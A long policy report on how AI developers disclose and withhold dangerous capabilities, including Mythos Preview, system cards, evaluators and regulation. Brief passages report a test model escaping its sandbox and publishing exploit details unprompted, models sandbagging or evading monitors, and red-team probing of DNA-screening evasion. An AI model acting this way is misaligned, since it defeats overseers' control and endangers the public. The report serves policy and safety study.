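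OpenAI disclosed the existence, domain and strength of the ability from the start, and withheld access to the full model. But its paper also gave other researchers much of what they needed to build their own. Two graduate students at Brown University trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and released it in August 2019, so withholding the weights had delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

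Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2 for publicity. The lack of obvious harm afterwards is only weak evidence that they were right. The caution may have been unnecessary, but delaying the release may also have helped people prepare, or GPT-2 may have written too poorly to be worth misusing.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar choice on 7 April 2026, with a model whose dangers were easier to demonstrate. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not plan to release the model publicly. It gave access and up to $100 million in usage credits to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

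Anthropic told the public a great deal about the ability. It published a 244-page model card, which, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was its first for a model it was not offering commercially. It also described three cases in which maintainers had already fixed the flaws. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to take complete control of a machine.

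For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can practically work back from the hash to the document, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, so publishing the details would have given attackers a long list of targets.

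Anthropic disclosed the ability's existence, domain and strength, but withheld the model and most of the details. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. The announcement undoubtedly drew attackers' attention to what AI could do. Anthropic accepted that risk because it expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to start work before then.

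### How governments and critics responded

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of large banks to a meeting in Washington on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting. He said officials wanted to make sure the bankers knew about the cyber risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

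The Federal Reserve then went without access to the model for at least three months, as ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reported in July. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic said it had offered to help the US government evaluate Mythos, but Platformer could not establish whether the government had accepted. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its results.

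The security technologist Bruce Schneier, the best-known critic, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), on the blog Schneier on Security, but he also thought the danger was real and that people were right to worry. Days later, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) on the same blog, he and David Lie wrote that Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly but had shown the public only "a highlight reel". They wanted independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for researchers. One reader commented on the essay that the supposed danger was marketing hype, like OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

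### The arguments for withholding and for disclosure

The argument for withholding has four premises:

1. *Some people would use the ability to do harm.* This is hard to dispute, although many of them would also need skills or equipment that the model can't supply.
2. *The information would help them.* Whether it does depends on the level of detail. A jailbreak helps much more than the name of a domain.
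3. *They would not soon get the ability without it.* They might, if other developers are close behind.
4. *A developer can publish later but can never take publication back.* This is true, but people remain exposed while they wait, and a developer that may always wait a little longer might never publish.

The argument for disclosure has three:

1. *People can protect themselves better if they know about a danger.* This holds only if they have some practical way to respond.
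2. *A developer is a poor judge of its own product.* That is a reason to let outsiders check the developer's work, but they could do so confidentially.
3. *Capable attackers will find out anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant.* Less capable attackers may not find out, and even a few months' delay can be useful.

Neither argument succeeds for every capability, because several of these premises depend on facts that vary by case. The Mythos episode provides evidence on the most disputed premises.

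### Would attackers have found the ability anyway?

Attackers could probably have used AI to find software flaws without Mythos, but not to exploit them as well. Schneier pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published findings with older, cheaper public models. One of Schneier's readers believed the researchers had told those models where to look, which would have made the task much easier than searching a whole program. Schneier also stressed that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack.

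Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assessed the two skills separately. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. By that measure Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

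Keeping quiet about AI's ability to find flaws would therefore have achieved little, since public models could already find them. Withholding a model that was months ahead at exploiting flaws gave defenders some time, but not the full seven months, because Anthropic itself released a filtered model of the same class in June.

### Could outsiders act on the information?

Some outsiders could act on it very effectively. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). After a month, the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software.

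Volunteers who maintain open-source software had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to them, and they had patched 75. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. The usual deadline had not yet passed for many of these bugs, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes. Even so, publishing more details would not have given the maintainers more time to patch.

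Organisations outside the programme knew about the danger but could not use the model to search their own code. Schneier and Lie were particularly concerned about medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software. Anthropic's staff know little about these systems, but someone with the right expertise could use a model like Mythos to attack them. Access to the model would have helped these organisations more than extra detail in the model card.

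Organisations could still take basic precautions. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* recommends installing security updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping thorough logs. An organisation needs to know only the domain and rough strength of the threat to see why these steps matter. The case for publicity is weaker for a biological threat, because human bodies can't be patched two weeks later the way software can.

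### Does secrecy let a developer grade itself?

In April, outsiders had to take much of Anthropic's evidence on trust. The company reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, but it did not disclose how often the model raised false alarms in its unfiltered output. Schneier and Lie considered this a serious gap, because a model that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them.

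Anthropic published something close to the missing figure in May. Reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated as high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. These percentages measure something different from the April figure, so they don't contradict it, but they make the model's severity ratings look less accurate. Anthropic may not have had such a large sample in April, but danger to the public would not have been a good reason to withhold these numbers, because they wouldn't help an attacker.

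Schneier was still dissatisfied in June. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models. A reader replied that he couldn't know this without the data he was asking for. Because of the secrecy, Schneier couldn't prove his claim and the public couldn't check Anthropic's.

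An outsider can check a developer's results without publishing the dangerous parts. The AI Security Institute, for example, published its test results for Mythos Preview without explaining how to attack a real network. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so it could not be sure how the model would do against a well-protected system.

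### Tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail. Charnock and colleagues propose it for models that developers use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining their own infrastructure. The developer would publish a general summary, with redactions where necessary, and give the details to regulators and trusted third parties through the secure channels that auditors already use.

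The proposed reports would cover a model's capabilities, its uses, its safety measures and the company's rules for it. A developer would report whenever its internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. One of the proposal's four most important items is how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones. Reporting these differences would reveal many disabled capabilities, since an internal model may lack the filters that customers encounter.

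Charnock and colleagues consider some kinds of safety information more dangerous to publish than others. A developer can usually explain in public how it trains a model to behave well without exposing a particular weakness. Publishing the design of a monitoring system is riskier, because an attacker or a misaligned model could use it to avoid detection, so Charnock and colleagues would put that design in a confidential report.

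The same approach works for disabled capabilities in products. The public summary would list each significant ability with its domain and rough strength. The conditions would go to regulators and evaluators, and the means of access only to evaluators.

### Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities

Security researchers have used a form of tiered disclosure for years. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Anthropic describes the usual convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is available if the patch comes sooner. The delay after a patch lets users install it before attackers can study the flaw.

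Before reporting an open-source flaw, Anthropic or an outside firm normally reproduces it, reassesses how serious it is, checks for an existing fix, and writes a detailed report. Meanwhile, the company publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the totals for 22 May as 1,596 vulnerabilities reported to 281 projects and 97 patched. The public can therefore follow the work's progress without learning where the unpatched flaws are.

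Fixing a flaw before publishing its details works for a jailbreak, because the developer owns the filter and can repair it. It works less well for a dangerous capability, because the developer can block the capability in its own product but not in a competitor's model, and there may be no single fix that would make publishing the details safe.

The incentives differ too. A software company that ignores a vulnerability report knows the researcher may publish it when the deadline passes. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model is both researcher and company, so nobody is pressing it to publish. Tiered disclosure could include a similar deadline for each withheld item, by which the developer must publish it or explain to a regulator why it is still dangerous.

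### Where tiers fail

Confidential information can leak. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), a consultancy's summary, refers to reports that someone gained unauthorised access to the model and that a third-party vendor was involved. As of 29 April, Anthropic had not named the vendor or explained exactly what went wrong. Digital Watch describes a case from Anthropic's testing in which researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape from an isolated computer and contact one of them. It did so, and then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

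Sharing details privately can be worthwhile even if they might leak. In the waterworks example, suppose the developer publishes the domain and gives the conditions only to a regulator and an evaluator, who help it repair the filter. The repair cuts the expected loss from $2.5 million to $1.5 million. If the details leak before the repair, the loss is $5.4 million, the same as if the developer had published them. Sharing is still better as long as the chance of such a leak is below about 26%. A developer can keep that chance low by telling fewer people and not giving every evaluator every detail.

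Politics can also decide who belongs to a tier. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June, after the US export order, some early testers such as Cisco kept their access to Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. A European regulator that relies on an American company's confidential briefings could be cut off in the same way.

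Evaluators may come to depend on the companies they assess, because a developer can choose who gets access, pay for the work, and decide whether to invite the same people back. Even an honest evaluator may soften a finding out of reluctance to offend an important client. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach that includes third-party evaluation and legal protection for evaluators and whistleblowers. Some developers now place evaluators inside their companies, which gives the evaluators a closer view but doesn't remove the dependence.

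Private briefings can leave nothing to check later. The bank chiefs' meeting in April produced no written record or public statement, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. If one of those banks is later attacked, its directors may have to show that they responded properly to a warning that nobody wrote down. The article proposes giving everyone who attends such a meeting a confidential written summary, which would keep the information secret while leaving evidence of the warning.

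Redactions have a similar problem, whether a law permits them or the developer makes them voluntarily. Readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains a jailbreak or an embarrassing test score. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may struggle to verify a developer's reports, but think developers have weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic if nobody outside the company reads the full record.

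Anthropic's use of hashes suggests a partial remedy. A developer could publish a hash of the complete report beside the redacted version, so that a court or regulator could later confirm that nobody had changed the original. But a hash can't show that the original was accurate, or that the developer had a good reason for each redaction. An independent reader would have to judge both from the full text, and would need the right to tell the public if the developer had hidden something for the wrong reason.

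## What system cards and safety frameworks say now

Few outsiders see developers' confidential reports, so most have to rely on system cards and safety frameworks to learn which capabilities a product contains but does not enable. Developers publish anywhere from a few pages to hundreds of pages of this material, and even the long documents leave some simple questions about disabled capabilities unanswered.

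### Three system cards compared

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is a year older and has seven pages, compared with about 210 in Anthropic's. The table compares these three documents. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2, each with a new card.

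| Question | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the card | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026, with changes up to 29 September | 19 September 2025 |
| Does it list the configurations that exist? | Yes: two products with the same weights, and a helpful-only version for testing | Partly: appendices cover some related products, and others have separate cards | Partly: it covers the model with and without reasoning |
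| Does it state which one each test used? | Mostly, but its statements about the biology tests conflict | Yes, for the main safety tests | In general terms: a near-final version |
| Does it report results without safeguards? | Yes | Yes, with filters off but trained refusals still in place | Yes, for dangerous knowledge and hacking |
| Does it describe what the developer suppressed? | It names the subjects that Fable's filters block | It describes stricter refusals for some users | It lists the crimes and subjects that the model or its filters refuse |
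| Does it mention unreleased tools or modes? | It announces future access to Mythos for security work | OpenAI added its "dots" agents on 29 September | No |
| Does it mark what the developer left out? | Partly: it refers readers to a risk report with redactions | Partly: the change log records a deleted chart | No |

All three companies report some results without safeguards, but they remove different ones. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 and sometimes a helpful-only version. OpenAI turns off its filters for Astra's main safety tests because it wants the model to meet its standard without them. Those scores measure how often Astra responds safely, but not what it could do if it stopped refusing.

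xAI writes only that it removed safeguards when it tested for dangerous knowledge and hacking. Grok 4 Fast has trained refusals, a standing instruction that contains xAI's safety policy, and input filters, and the card doesn't specify which of these xAI removed. The model solved 30% of the challenges in CyBench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. Readers can't tell whether it failed the rest or refused some of them.

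### Conflicting statements about who took the test

In its system card, Anthropic promises to state which configuration it evaluated in each section. In its summary of the catastrophic risk tests, it writes that "all the evaluations in this section" used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, Anthropic explains that several biology scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals would have lowered the results, but it doesn't specify there which scores.

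The card also describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently. One passage describes Mythos as having "no safeguards", while others describe its safeguards as more permissive than Fable's. The second description must be closer to the truth, since Anthropic would not have needed a helpful-only version if Mythos never refused.

This affects one of the card's most important conclusions, Anthropic's judgement that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons (CB-2). Anthropic cited weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that only an expert would catch. But it also writes that some of these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the red teamers used. If so, the released weights could be a little better at this work than the red teaming suggests. Anthropic ran its automated tests for novel weapons on the final version,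 so the conclusion doesn't rest on the earlier snapshot alone.

### One model across several documents

Anthropic describes its public product, Fable, and its restricted one, Mythos, in a single system card, so a buyer of Fable can read what Mythos does. OpenAI spreads this information across more documents. Before the launch, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that only a group of testers would at first have access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and that a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, would follow. This was good practice, because customers knew about the restricted capability before they could buy the product.

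OpenAI then released a separate model for security work in November, which has its own system card. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. This suggests that OpenAI trained it further and did not just remove a filter, so the model's scores are an uncertain guide to what the ordinary Astra could do with its filters off.

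OpenAI also has a separate document for a life-sciences model. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers medicinal chemistry and genomics, and has a section on "trust-based access". A security or biology team trying to learn what OpenAI withholds from ordinary customers may therefore have to read several documents.

The Astra card does disclose a restriction that depends on who is asking. OpenAI trained the model so that its refusals can be stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and can cover more subjects that have both harmless and harmful uses. It also trained Astra to apply tighter limits to users known or predicted to be under 18. A virologist flagged by mistake would get a less capable product than a colleague with the same subscription. The passage doesn't mention whether OpenAI notifies flagged users. Without notice, the virologist would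 have trouble working out why the two accounts behaved differently.

### How hard developers look for hidden abilities

A system card can report a capability accurately only if the developer has tried hard to elicit it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Its standard was the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should match the skills of likely attackers when testing a model.

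| Developer and model | Elicitation methods that the institute found |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More computing time, agent software, revised prompts, tools and helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Repeated attempts and tools; also extra training, agent software and prompting, without a list of which tests used them |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agent software, tools, repeated attempts and revised prompts |
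| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned |

Even the companies that reported their methods used different ones for different subjects. Google DeepMind gave Gemini between 10 and 50 attempts at its cybersecurity tests and 50 retries at tests of deception. The institute's entry for Gemini includes no helpful-only version, so refusals may have lowered some of the scores.

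The comparison lists elicitation as "not mentioned" for Meta and for all three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. These companies may have done elicitation, but readers can't judge a low score without information about it. The omission is especially unhelpful for Llama 4 and R1, because they are open-weight models.

The result also depends on which document the institute read. Its entry for xAI concerns Grok 4, but the card for Grok 4 Fast, published in September 2025, mentions removing safeguards and giving the model tools for its hacking tests. A comparison based on that card could have recorded these measures, though they are modest.

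*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the safety measures in the code's third draft, and for most measures they found relevant passages from at least five companies. But they weren't assessing compliance, and a sentence in a framework can match a measure without showing that the company applied the measure to a particular model. The institute's table is narrower but more useful for disabled capabilities, because it concerns tests on named models.

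### Thresholds for the model and thresholds for the product

A developer can apply the danger thresholds in its safety framework either to a model's underlying ability or to the product with its safeguards on, and this choice can determine whether a threshold is crossed. On the Firefox exploit test, for example, the model underlying Fable 5 would have crossed a 50% threshold, but the filtered product would not have.

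Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their main thresholds to a model's underlying ability. Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons, called CB-1, is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached this threshold and therefore applies filters, access controls, a bug bounty and protection against theft of the weights. It separately judges the remaining risk to be "low, but still not negligible".

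OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. The company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

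Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, this means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance at each step. OpenAI took measures against internal risks that a filter on the public product would not have addressed. It encrypted the saved copies of the model, limited who could use them, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task. It also required the model to pass an alignment test before employees could use it. It paused internal work that didn't comply.

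xAI reached its conclusion about the product with its safeguards on. xAI wrote that "with these mitigations" Grok 4 Fast presented a low overall risk, and it cautioned that a high score on its tests indicates ability and not necessarily more danger. That is a fair distinction. However, the card contains no score at which xAI would have changed its mind, so readers can't tell how much the conclusion depends on the safeguards.

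Developers can publish test results both for the finished product and for the model without its filters. Judging the finished product makes sense because most people will use that version, and a threshold based on ability alone would treat a carefully guarded model as just as dangerous as an unguarded one with the same abilities. But attackers can get past filters, developers lift them for vetted customers, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without them.

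### What developers publish after a model crosses a threshold

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains CB-1 and CB-2, Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against the policy's thresholds and publishing the results, whether or not a model crosses one. But Anthropic adds that it may "spend less time discussing" whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. This saves work when the answer wouldn't affect the release. It also means that Anthropic may write least about the strength of the abilities it guards most carefully, which are the ones outside readers would most like to know about.

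OpenAI listed Astra's Critical rating first in its safety overview. In November it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives OpenAI credit "for admitting this rather than dodging", but doubts that its safeguards would be enough if it mattered most.

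Both companies also have a second framework for legal compliance. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that it may define catastrophic risk differently from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the computing thresholds in the law. A reader who finds that a model is below a threshold therefore needs to check which framework the threshold comes from.

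### Risk reports and system cards

Anthropic publishes its findings in system cards and risk reports. Each system card covers a new release and any change it makes to the company's view of the risks. Risk reports appear less often, cover all of the company's models together, and describe the threats and protections in much more detail. The latest risk report came out in August 2026 and describes the company as of 15 July.

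The division has some advantages. A dangerous ability may depend on how Anthropic uses several models internally, and a card for one model is a poor place to explain that. The cards also keep the assessment up to date between risk reports. The September card, for instance, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests led to several incidents.

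But the card's explanation is incomplete. Anthropic writes there that the remaining danger from known weapons is not negligible "for reasons discussed in our most recent Risk Report", and the public copy of that report is labeled as redacted in its file name.

OpenAI puts more of this material in the cards themselves. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on internal deployment, threat modelling and safeguards, alongside the capability tests. This is more convenient for a customer interested in one model. Anthropic's comprehensive report is probably the more useful format for a regulator who wants to know how the company's public, restricted and internal models relate to one another.

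### What outside evaluators can check

In late 2026, an outside test revealed a weakness that a test of the finished product would have missed. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied the same version of the model in several configurations. One had all the production safeguards, another had the biology classifiers turned off, and a third, called "railfree", had neither the biology classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards.

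SecureBio asked versions of the model with and without production safeguards for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. The versions with safeguards refused every request. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1%, whereas previous OpenAI models had refused every request in the same test. The model's own refusals, one of the product's two layers of protection, were therefore almost missing, but the classifiers hid the problem. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

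The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same task, slightly below the 72.8% scored by the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra. Refusals had hidden considerable ability in both models. In its tests of biological knowledge, SecureBio excludes refused questions from the score and warns that the results don't describe the help available to ordinary users. Developers could use the same wording in their own cards as a simple way to distinguish a model's ability from what users can access.

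SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the most out of the model. SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its preliminary findings only four days later and delivered the final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, so customers used the model for about two weeks before they could read about the problem.

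Evaluators who work inside a company for longer could see more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

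For disabled capabilities, the scope of these agreements matters at least as much as the right to publish. An evaluator asked to study one model's alignment may never come across a gated tool or an internal version of another model. Employee-like access should make such discoveries more likely. The public would also learn more if each evaluator listed the configurations it could test and those it requested but did not receive.

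Readers can already compare Anthropic's own judgement with METR's work. In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic wrote that METR's testing was consistent with this assessment.

In early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz therefore objected when Anthropic decided days later that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. The decision doesn't flatly contradict METR's central estimate, which is just under the threshold of 2, but the gap is much smaller than the estimate's uncertainty. Without METR's figure, readers would have had only Anthropic's conclusion.

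Even with good access, testers can't rule out that a model is deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. Its successor scored slightly lower on some biology tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz worries that the two might be connected. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use. But it found the model unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A low score from such a model is weaker evidence that an ability is absent than the same score from a simpler one.

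### Too long to read

Critics complain that system cards, such as the 319-page one for Fable 5, are too long for most people to read. Even people who review the cards regularly skip parts of them. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, says it will "gloss over the things that did not much change" since earlier cards. Readers can easily miss a new restriction in a document that largely repeats the previous one.

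The length is defensible. Mowshowitz accepts that many routine passages have to be there "in case something goes wrong", and an evaluator can't check a summary without the details behind it. Both companies also begin with an overview. Anthropic explains in the second paragraph of its four-page overview that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and OpenAI's overview has seven numbered points. But neither overview has a simple list of every configuration, what it blocks and which tests used it. Such a list would fit on one page and help most readers more than a shorter card would.

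### Developers grading their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI choose most of the tests, run them, and decide whether the results cross a threshold. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's decisions as "a function of vibes", because it gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement without stating in advance what result would cross the threshold. He still thinks most of the decisions are good and agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold.

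Anthropic publishes some numbers of this kind. It treats scores above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1, as it had already assumed. On a test of harmful influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test was too easy to distinguish strong models from one another and used simulated people as targets.

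Those are legitimate objections to the test, but Anthropic could have raised them before it saw the score. If a developer sets a threshold and then discounts the test when a model reaches it, readers will wonder whether any score would have counted. The developer would be more convincing if it replaced a test that is no longer useful before the next model is ready, or treated the threshold as crossed until a better test is available.

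Expert opinion isn't always a firmer basis for a decision. Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4 on how much it helped them plan an attack. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. Anthropic publishes the individual ratings, so readers can see the disagreement. It admits that being fully confident about whether a model has crossed CB-1 is difficult, so it applies the safeguards when the evidence is unclear.

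OpenAI has faced similar criticism for how it interpreted evidence. Because it had not seen Astra hide its reasoning in ordinary-looking text, it inferred that the model might be able to evade monitoring mainly on simpler tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, another review on LessWrong, argues that this and several of the card's other claims about alignment go beyond the evidence. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its limitations and acknowledged that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

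### Changes after publication

Developers also revise cards after publishing them. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in its first month. It corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had produced, rewrote a section on how the model reasons about its graders, removed a chart it thought was confusing, and added three products in appendices. Anthropic corrected its card for Mythos Preview within a day. It removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to Mythos Preview.

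Some corrections to system cards affect their main conclusions. On 25 June Anthropic changed the alignment risk rating in the Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low". In September it raised the rating to "low" for the new models. Someone comparing the September rating with the original June card would have seen no change, although Anthropic was reporting an increase.

A model's reported scores can also change without any revision to its original card. Anthropic updated a virology test for its September card and retested earlier models on it. On the old version, Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 had scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic publishes both sets of figures and doesn't consider the differences meaningful. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally released, so a comparison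 in a new card may not describe the product that customers first used.

Both companies respond to the problem with dated change logs, which are much better than silent edits. xAI's card has only the date of its last update. But even a change log doesn't preserve the old text, as the revised Fable 5 card showed. Numbered versions at permanent addresses would let customers find the card that was current when they bought the product.

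## What the law makes developers report

Developers wrote the first system cards and safety frameworks voluntarily. The European Union and California now require the largest developers to report on dangerous capabilities, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws has a category for disabled capabilities. A developer's duty to report one depends mainly on whether the capability is part of the model or the software around it, and on how much damage the capability could do.

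### The EU code of practice

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep documentation and respect copyright. Article 55 also requires the few whose models carry systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Systemic risk roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Following the code doesn't conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

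The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Before the first 26 companies signed, Meta had announced that it would not, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The companies that published least about elicitation in 2025 are therefore mostly outside the code, although the Act still applies to any of their models on the EU market.

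Disabled capabilities come up mainly in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. It applies to models with systemic risk, not to complete AI systems such as chatbots or coding agents. But developers assessing a model should also consider the software that someone might foreseeably build around it.

### What goes into a Model Report

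Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Measure 7.1 requires a description of every version the company offers or uses, including how their safeguards and risks differ. Anthropic would have to describe both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and probably the helpful-only version too, since the code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself.

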